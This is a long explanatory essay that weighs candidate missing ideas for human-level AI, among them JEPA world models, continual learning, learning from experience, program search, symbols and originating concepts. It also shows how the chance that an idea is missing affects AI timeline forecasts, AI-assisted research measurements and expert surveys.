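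Chen and colleagues disagree with Chollet about whether intelligence depends on how efficiently a system learns. Critics say that language models need far more data than a child does. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a year. That is true of skill at chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. A model could therefore have human-level intelligence by Chen and colleagues' standard but not by Chollet's. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

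### Does general intelligence exist?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general, so there is no general ability for machines to match. They therefore reject the question of whether one missing idea blocks human-level AI. They say evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and people feel general only because they can't perceive their blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a computer.

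Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that brains are general in Turing's sense, since they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these. For example, almost all the possible rules that assign "yes" or "no" to every string of 60 binary digits have no pattern. The only way to store such a rule is to list all its answers, which takes about 144 petabytes, so no person could learn it.

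They are right about the number of rules, but it matters less than they suggest, because hardly anyone needs to learn a rule without a pattern. Deutsch claims that people can understand anything that has an explanation, and a random list of answers has none. He adds that people use pencil and paper or a computer when a problem is too complicated for an unaided brain. For example, people wrote the best chess programs, even though Carlsen can't beat them.

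Deutsch's own claim is hard to test. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people may struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. If Deutsch is right, those without brain damage could do so with the necessary knowledge and interest, but no experiment could give an adult a different childhood to test this.

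Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at any important task they do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They also argue that a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. That holds when the tasks have little in common, but training on one task can also help with another, as it has in language models that learn translation, programming and mathematics together. If general intelligence doesn't exist, no single idea can produce it, but some ideas could still make systems learn much faster. Goldfeder and colleagues propose better world models, among others.

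## Which ideas have been proposed as the missing one, and how have they fared?

LeCun, one of the researchers behind that proposal, left Meta in November 2025 to build world models. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion the following March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). He uses "world model" to mean a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action, according to Brown University (2026). People make such predictions when they decide not to balance a full glass on the arm of a sofa. LeCun said at Davos that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs", according to Kahn. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered language models a dead end in July.

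Others are also building world models. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. It also describes World Labs, a company founded by Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li that focuses on three-dimensional space. LeCun's own contribution is about what the model should predict.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Some world models predict the next video frame pixel by pixel. Video of a street includes fluttering leaves and ripples in puddles, which nobody can predict in detail and which rarely matter. In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the next frame instead. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a list of numbers, z, and can leave out details like the leaves. A second network, the predictor, takes z and an action, a, and predicts the list for the next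 frame.

The danger is that it leaves out everything. If the encoder produces the same list for every frame, the predictor is always right, but the lists are useless. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent this "collapse" by training both networks to reduce a loss with two terms:

‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_(t+1)‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted list and the real one. The second applies to Z, the lists for a whole batch of frames. Each list is a point in space, and the term measures how far the spread of these points along each of 1,024 random directions departs from a standard bell curve. If all the points coincide, they have no spread and the penalty is large. The constant λ, usually 0.1, sets how much this term counts.

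A user directs the trained system by giving it a picture of the goal. The system encodes the picture as a list of numbers, tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to that list. It carries out the first few actions, takes in the new scene and plans again.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict representations of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, they took the targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This video came with a record of the arm's movements, but not of the task or whether it was completed.

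The system then controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in the robot data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements, managed 15% and 10%. Cosmos, which predicts video, failed every attempt at this task and took four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. These figures come from only ten attempts per task in each laboratory. Assran and colleagues also helped the robot considerably by giving it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and by trying several camera positions until one worked well.

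Progress since then has mostly been in simulation. LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights, and one chip can train it in a few hours. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object in a simulated scene suddenly jumped to another place, but much less when the colour suddenly changed, which suggests that it had learned something about how objects move. LeWorldModel could plan only a short way ahead, so in *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained the same network to suggest promising actions, which the planner then refines. Average success on ten simulated tasks rose from 50.9% with LeWorldModel to 93.5%. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, it rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. In November, *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) introduced a version that accepts goals in words instead of pictures.

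Some evidence supports LeCun's view of what a model should predict. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which training a video model to predict, not training it to reconstruct pixels, made its internal representations useful for choosing actions. In a study released on 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026).

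It is less clear that human-level AI needs this architecture. Physical Intelligence's home-tidying robots did much longer jobs than moving a cup, and they used a different design, which grew out of a model trained on pictures and text. The program that GPT-6 Astra, a language model, wrote to predict the guards in its maze game was a world model by LeCun's definition. He seems to be right that agents need to predict the consequences of their actions. His case for a separate design is strongest where nobody can write down the rules, such as those for how a wet plate slides through a gripper.

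### Learning on the job

A home robot that learns which drawer sticks should still know it next week. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model, developed with LeCun, that adjusts during planning when, for example, an object weighs less than expected. Most language models can't learn lasting lessons this way because their weights stay fixed after release. Developers keep them fixed partly because the same weights serve millions of people, so one customer's private information or false beliefs could affect the answers others get. Safety tests on the released model also wouldn't cover weights that changed afterwards.

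Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that this is the main obstacle in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent over a hundred hours getting language models to help with his podcast, for instance with rewriting transcripts, and rated them five out of ten. He complained that he couldn't coach them as he would an employee, who improves over months by noticing her own mistakes. The usual substitute is to improve the written instructions, which he compared to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and gives the next student, who has also never played, written notes on what went wrong.

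Kahn reports that Hassabis has named continual learning as one of several gaps, along with learning from a few examples, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), a transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts continual learning at the centre of the company's research, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

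### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

Continuing to train the model on whatever it encounters is the obvious remedy, but this can overwrite what it has already learned, because the same weights store many things at once. For example, a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1, correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose it is then trained on a single new case, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is 0. The network now gets the new case right but outputs 4 for the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but training on the new case alone does not lead to them.

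Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, reduces it but requires access to the old data. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) explains that forgetting grows with how far an update moves the model. Its experiments wrote one fact after another into the same weights. Varied examples of a fact helped a model use it in new questions more than repetition did. Some facts were only partly forgotten. The model stopped giving the correct answer but still assigned it a higher probability than before it had learned the fact.

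*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced much of the forgetting to words that are missing from the new training text. At each step, training raises the score of the word that comes next and lowers the scores of all the others. If a developer trains an English-speaking model on Korean text, most English words never come next, so every step lowers their scores a little. A standard training algorithm then magnifies these small changes. Correcting this during training removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings; the eighth was too unstable to count.

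*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) describes another method. A layer of a network transforms some patterns in its input much more strongly than others, so the method freezes how the layer handles the strongest patterns and allows changes only to the weakest. Models still learned the new task with as much as 99% of the possible directions of change frozen, and in large models the method nearly eliminated forgetting. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on other people's examples, because it tends to leave the strongest directions unchanged.

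These methods make it safer to update a model but don't decide what it should learn. An employee who hears a joke, an instruction and a false rumour on the same day knows which to remember. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that online reinforcement learning was the best way to keep up with changing facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward. Prompts adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones. The paper concludes that continual learning is "not a single capability", which makes it less likely that one idea will supply it.

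### How far notes can go

A model with fixed weights can still take its own history as input. In 2025, several companies offered models that could take in about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. That would cover 15 working days for an office worker who reads, hears and writes 50,000 words a day. For anything longer, the model needs notes, which are useful for facts ("the customer in Leeds pays late") but much less useful for skills, as Patel's saxophone example suggests.

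GPT-6.2 mastered the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games with fixed weights, although it did worse when it had only its notes to go on. However, each game lasts only hours. The leading models' failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee fits Patel's argument better, although Epoch tested separate tasks, and other weaknesses could explain the result. A direct test of his argument would give a model and a new employee the same job and the same feedback for six months, then compare how much each improves.

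Developers also do a slow kind of continual learning by releasing a new version every few months, which they can train on what went wrong with the last one. This may eventually teach models about problems that many customers share, but not about one shop's regulars.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects, and Sutton want AI systems to learn mostly from their own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have nearly exhausted the best human data and that imitation can't take AI far beyond human knowledge. Their proposed agents would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, rather than from short, separate conversations. Rewards would come from measurements of the world rather than from human judges, who might reject a good suggestion because it looks strange. A health assistant,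 for example, could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate which of its suggestions work.

Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver left DeepMind in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues this approach.

Sutton presented a fuller design in August 2025. He calls it OaK, short for "options and knowledge", and it starts with no built-in knowledge of any particular world. An OaK agent would repeat five steps:

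1. It finds features of its experience that might be useful, such as whether a door is open.
2. It sets itself the task of bringing about the most promising ones.
3. For each task, it learns an option, which is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns to predict where each option leads and how much reward comes along the way.
5. It plans with these predictions, and keeps the features that turn out to help.

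Options shorten long plans. A robot that makes ten small movements a second needs 3,000 of them to cross a building in five minutes, but the same trip may take only a dozen options, such as opening the door and calling the lift. The agent can also build new features from old ones, so OaK is an attempt to specify how a machine could form its own concepts as well as learn ours.

Nobody has built a complete OaK agent. Sutton acknowledges that some steps lack reliable methods, above all generating good new features and learning continually with deep networks. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem by training a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Each test covered only the current task, so the network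 had become worse at learning rather than forgotten earlier tasks. Reinitialising a few little-used units at every step kept it adaptable.

The results of 2026 support part of the argument for learning from experience. Reinforcement learning has taken language models well beyond imitation in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt. But those models were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which Sutton regards as the wrong foundation. The only systems that have become superhuman without starting from human writing did so in closed worlds such as chess.

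### Programs and symbols

Chollet proposes combining neural networks with program search. He distinguishes thinking that judges by resemblance, as when someone recognises a face, from thinking that works with exact steps, like a recipe or a proof. Neural networks do the first well, and he thinks the second is most naturally expressed as a program. A program found from only a few examples, as in the ARC puzzles, can be correct for every input, whereas a network usually needs many examples and may still be wrong outside their range.

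Finding the program is difficult. With 100 possible operations, there are 10^16 eight-step programs. If a network can narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only 6,561 programs remain. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a laboratory, Ndea, in January 2025 to develop this kind of search.

An earlier system, DreamCoder (2021), shows how program search can also produce new concepts. It solved small problems by writing programs, looked for pieces that kept recurring in its solutions, and added them to its language as single operations. With this library, it took less than ten minutes to find a program that sorts a list of numbers. Kevin Ellis and colleagues estimated that a search using only the original operations would have taken more than 10^72 years. Although the new operations were combinations of old ones, they let the system find programs it could not otherwise have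 found.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. In one experiment, he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it answered 1110. It had learned to output 0 in the last place, while a person would have concluded that the output is the same as the input. Marcus wants AI to combine learning with operations on variables, such as "output = x", that work for any x. Researchers call such combinations neurosymbolic.

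Language models have since overcome the original failure. The transformer's attention mechanism can copy almost any word from earlier in a text without a hand-written rule. But Marcus still claims he was right. In July 2025 he wrote that models such as o3 had "accidentally vindicated" neurosymbolic AI, because they did better when they could write and run code.

This view has some support, since many of the most reliable results of 2026 depend on symbolic tools, including the proofs that Lean checked. Chollet could make a similar claim. He suggested in December 2024 that o3 might be searching through possible chains of reasoning, which he described as programs in natural language. If so, a language model already had the ingredient he considered missing.

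But neither man predicted that it would arrive in this form. Marcus called for systems with built-in knowledge and explicit models of how things work, and Chollet for a dedicated search over programs. Developers instead trained a general network and gave it access to ordinary programming tools. The network determines when to write a program, what to put in it and whether to rely on the result. Astra didn't need the tools to win the ARC-AGI-3 games. Exact, checkable steps have proved very useful, but a separate design to produce them looks much less necessary than it did in 2024.

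The same goes for the other candidates. Notes are a crude form of lasting memory, and a simulation written in code is a kind of world model. A critic could reply that a person doesn't have to write a program before crossing a room full of furniture, and that such substitutes will remain slow or unreliable outside a computer. This is still a good argument where robots are concerned.

### Where ideas come from

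In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange with fellow AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that current systems lack something harder to supply with a tool. He distinguishes ideas that a mind copies from ideas that originate in it, which other people may already have had. He thinks a child forms the concept of a chair largely by herself, then learns that other people call it "chair". He argues that language models learn such concepts mainly by copying.

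He doubts that they can learn from text how to originate ideas. Published mathematics contains very few of the false starts and half-formed guesses that led to it, and even mathematicians who write about how they think can't observe most of the process. He also objects to judging AI by the growing number of tasks it can do. When a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, the task may have required less of it than we thought.

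He also thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. A computer doesn't contain them by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Evolution found them through an immense search, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them.

Demski agreed that the models of the time did badly on truly novel problems. When he asked one to prove a new theorem, it usually assumed what it was supposed to prove, and newer versions only made the mistake harder to spot. But he thought the weakness was a matter of degree. He cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a label to elements it already had.

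Another participant, Mateusz, compared fixing one weakness after another to whack-a-mole, because another always appears. Demski answered that developers can keep going for as long as they like, because a failed experiment in AI capabilities sets them back little and they can try again. He added that AI could speed up research on its own successors by doing the routine work, without being very creative. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would help much, because most people never have the necessary kind of idea, however much free time they get.

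The mathematical results of November 2026 have made Demski's observation about proofs out of date. They are also strong evidence against the view that language models are barely creative, although Benson-Tilsen could still say that the models work with concepts they copied from people.

AlphaZero is more direct evidence against any claim that neural networks can't originate concepts, because by his definition it originated the human chess concepts found in its network. But it had the rules of the game and unlimited practice. Whether a system can originate concepts when nobody supplies the rules, as the child does with chairs, is still an open question.

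### One idea or several?

| Candidate | Prediction | Test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models that predict representations | Language models won't lead to capable robots or human-level AI | New chores in unfamiliar homes | JEPA systems do short tasks. Other designs tidy new homes, but no robot does any chore on request |
| Continual learning | Models with fixed weights can't replace an employee | Months of work with feedback | Not properly tested. Notes and long contexts are enough for games, and forgetting is becoming easier to control |
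| Learning from experience | Agents that learn from their own actions will surpass those that imitate people | Results beyond the human examples | Confirmed where a computer can check attempts, but starting from human text. No complete OaK agent exists |
| Program search | Networks need it to adapt to new problems | ARC-AGI | Language models score above 95% on all three versions without a separate search program |
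| Symbols and rules | Networks can't reason reliably without them | Long, exact reasoning | Models use code and proof checkers, but learned to do so without built-in symbolic knowledge |
| Originating ideas | Current methods won't produce much creative thought | Concepts that nobody supplied | Models have had new mathematical ideas. Nobody has clearly shown a new concept from a language model |

These proposals differ in substance as well as emphasis. Sutton puts reward at the centre of intelligence, whereas LeCun once compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake and learning by prediction to the cake itself. Marcus wants to build in structure that Sutton thinks a system should discover for itself. Benson-Tilsen thinks several ideas are missing and doesn't claim to know what they are, and Deutsch thinks nobody has had the crucial one yet.

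The number of experts who say something is missing is weak evidence for any particular candidate. If exactly one idea is missing, at most one of the six candidates in the table can be it, so their average probability can't be higher than one in six, however confident their supporters are.

Researchers have started to combine the candidates, though. OaK includes a world model and continual learning. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) plans with both a JEPA and symbolic descriptions, and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) proposes a neurosymbolic JEPA. If human-level AI turns out to need a combination like these, then several ideas were missing, along with the work of making them fit together.

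The single-idea view is most likely to be right if the critics are describing different effects of the same gap. Hassabis listed at least four shortcomings but thought one or two breakthroughs might be enough, which makes sense only if one breakthrough can fix several of them. A method that learned as much from one experience as a person does might improve a robot's world model, let an AI system learn on the job and reduce its need for human data. Nobody has yet found such a method or shown that one exists.

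## What would a missing idea mean for forecasts?

Most published forecasts of AI extrapolate from trends, and nobody can tell from a trend when someone will discover such a method. Forecasters measure how fast some ability is growing, choose a level they think would be enough, and calculate when the trend will reach it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this approach to predict an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Its forecasts relied on the time horizon, the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collects the data. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that two of them had cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling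 time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, lowering the required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3 = 6.3). His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

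Forecasters estimate the doubling time of AI time horizons from data, but they have to judge which horizon to set as the target. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, but that also assumes that more of the same progress leads to the goal. If an idea is missing, the line can keep rising for years without getting there, and until progress stalled, the graph would look the same as if nothing were missing.

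Trend forecasters can answer that past trends already include the effects of new ideas. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Anyone who extends a long trend therefore assumes that useful ideas will keep coming at roughly the usual rate. That assumption is reasonable for ideas like those that produced the trend, but it is a poor guide to an idea that nobody has had yet.

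### A simple model of arriving ideas

Suppose that human-level AI needs k more ideas, and that they arrive at random at an average rate of r per year. The chance of having them all within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rt) · [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The part after the minus sign is the chance of having fewer than k ideas by then. With r = 0.1 and t = 10, the chances of zero, one and two ideas are 37%, 37% and 18%, which leaves 8% for three or more.

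We don't know k, the number of new ideas needed, so the last row of this table gives a 30% weight to none, 40% to one and 30% to three.

| Ideas needed | Chance within ten years, r = 0.1 | Chance within ten years, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 63% | 86% |
| Three | 8% | 32% |
| Weighted average | 58% | 74% |

All the inputs are illustrative, and the results are the chances of having the ideas, not of having built human-level AI with them. More than half of the 58% comes from the assumed 30% chance that nothing is missing, so people who disagree only about that number can make very different forecasts.

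In this model, if one idea is needed and r is 0.1, the average wait is ten years. If ten years pass without the idea, the average remaining wait is still ten years, unlike in a trend forecast. The delay may also be evidence that r is lower than people thought. Someone who initially thought 0.1 and 0.2 were equally likely should now put the chance of 0.1 at 73%.

The size of the ideas matters as well, even when the average wait is the same. One large idea arriving at a rate of 0.1 a year takes ten years on average, and so do ten small ones arriving at a rate of one a year.

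| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large idea | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| Ten small ideas | 3% | 54% | 99.5% |

If Hanson is right that progress consists of many small steps, extrapolating a trend is a sensible way to forecast it, because the irregularities of small steps average out. If Deutsch is right that a breakthrough is needed, it could come next year or not for decades, and a forecast with a narrow range of dates would be overconfident.

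### Where the numbers come from

The Median Group, a research group, has published a model for forecasting AI timelines. Its central assumption, quoted in the forum post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, is that AI progress relies on "accumulating insights", meaning advances in understanding that improve AI without using more resources. The group uses the model to try to separate the effect of insights from that of growing computing power, which it thought would not be enough.

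Any such forecast needs a rate of discovery and an estimate of how much is left to discover. History gives some guidance about the rate. The study that attributed about nine-tenths of algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 to two changes suggests a rate of about 0.2 a year if both count as ideas of the right kind. Deutsch would say neither does. On his account, by 2012 the field had gone 60 years without the crucial idea. If the rate r had been 0.1 a year throughout, the chance of that would have been e^(−6), or about one in 400. Someone who accepts his history should use a lower rate, unless they think the much larger number of researchers today has raised it.

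Forecasters can't tell from history how many ideas remain, so they have to rely on opinion. In 2012 Robin Hanson reported asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, which implies 200 to 400 years for the whole distance at the same pace. But the researchers could not know the whole distance, and the pace did not stay the same. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would be enough, but their answers are evidence only about whether any ideas are missing, not how many.

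Other models estimate how much computation advanced AI would need and leave out new ideas. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes one such model, which Epoch AI uses to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The default inputs extend historical trends, and they give a median date of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch AI noted that these inputs did not represent its staff's overall view. Extrapolated inputs are easier to defend than guesses about undiscovered ideas, but transformative AI may still require such ideas.

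### Can AI find the idea?

The calculations so far assume a constant rate of discovery, but AI could raise it. If it does, the expected number of ideas found over the whole period replaces rt in the formula. If r starts at 0.1 and doubles once over the ten years, the chance of finding three ideas rises from 8% to 18%. If r doubles every two years, the chance is 99%. The forecast then depends more on whether AI can help find the missing ideas than on how many there are.

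*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this ability, choosing experiments, by giving AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The published example, which is not part of the test, is to choose text from a large, messy collection of web pages in nine languages to train a small language model. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI programmer, the same one in every run, writes the code and carries out the experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

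Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same programmer and the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. A model's "compute multiplier" is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so on average it would need about 17 hours of computing time to match a result that took the expert 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled about every 15 months both before and after that date.

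The experiments were not very original. An AI model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they departed from published methods. Some followed known recipes, some combined known components, and some changed a component's structure. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions didn't either. Of the human submissions, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a new method, so the test doesn't show that people are better at it.

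TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, because the researchers supplied the problems. They also supplied a reliable score, whereas someone looking for a missing idea may have no score to show whether they are getting closer. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to choosing a problem. It asked models to pick the better proposal from pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for the researchers' agreement with one another.

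When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast because it assumes that the abilities they didn't measure, including choosing problems, improve just as fast. Anyone who thinks a new idea is needed has good reason to doubt that assumption.

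Developers may already be getting substantial help from AI. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). After that estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress.

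Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have another explanation. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still too weak then to do much research. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have come from adopting the same method later. If so, it shows how much one good idea can speed up progress, but not that AI can find the next one.

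### Faster falls in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of their training. The measure is loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured it for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on in-house code that it had kept out of their training.

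*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token grew by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

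A better base model gives later training a stronger start, but its loss doesn't include the effects of that training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Reasoning models, one of the most important advances of the period, therefore hardly show up on this graph. The orbit experiments give another reason for caution, since a network predicted planets' positions very accurately without learning the law of gravity.

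The graph also doesn't show why loss started to fall faster. The cause could be one new idea, many small ones, more computation or help from AI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that the default should be the most ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power. Mowshowitz adds that the sample of code was small and that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Broader indices of capability don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

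### How abrupt would the change be?

If gw is right, the drop in loss is a small example of what might happen after a major discovery. Developers have been building data centres for their existing methods, and they could use the same chips for a new one. The later the idea comes, the more computing power they will have for it. If developers normally quadruple the computation they use each year, and someone finds a method that needs only a hundredth as much for the same result, the first full-size model trained with it would deliver more than three years of normal progress at once (log₄ 100 = 3.3).

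Some ideas also look unimpressive until someone tries them on a large model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient for a small model but four times as efficient for a model trained with 100,000 times as much computation. A researcher who tried such an idea only on a small model might abandon it, while a company that tried it at full scale would see a sudden jump.

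The usual reply is that new ideas need years of engineering before they work well. Researchers popularised backpropagation in 1986, but deep networks didn't take over image recognition until 2012, when there was enough data and chips were fast enough. The transformer appeared in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Sutton's OaK design still lacks reliable methods for some of its main steps, and more chips wouldn't let a robot that learns by handling real dishes practise much faster. In the simple model, a three-year delay between idea and working system would reduce the chance of human-level AI within ten years from 63% to 50% if one idea is needed, and from 8% to 3% if three are.

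The delay can be much shorter when an idea fits systems that already exist. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and announced o3, which far surpassed it, that December. A continual learning method that worked with existing language models might spread as quickly, but one that required a new kind of network would probably take longer. AI can now do much of the programming, which should shorten the delay in either case, but researchers still need computing power to test their work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it plausible that limited computing power will cap the acceleration at several times today's pace. An abrupt change is therefore most likely if the missing idea modifies today's models and developers can test it quickly.

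### What experts and company leaders expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey with much later dates than the AI Futures Project's. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually accurate record) expected it in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that surpassed nearly all scientists, lawyers and programmers would still not qualify if the best tenth of crisis negotiators did better.

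The institute also asked participants to assume that this would happen by the end of the century. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance of that and gives 2050 as the median date, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The assumption excludes the cases in which a necessary idea takes a very long time to arrive, which are the cases that matter most to someone who thinks one is missing.

Leaders of AI companies have given much earlier dates, usually for less demanding milestones. Dario Amodei wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In 2025 Demis Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, even though he thought it might still need one or two breakthroughs. Company leaders know about unpublished results, but they also benefit when investors believe AGI is close.

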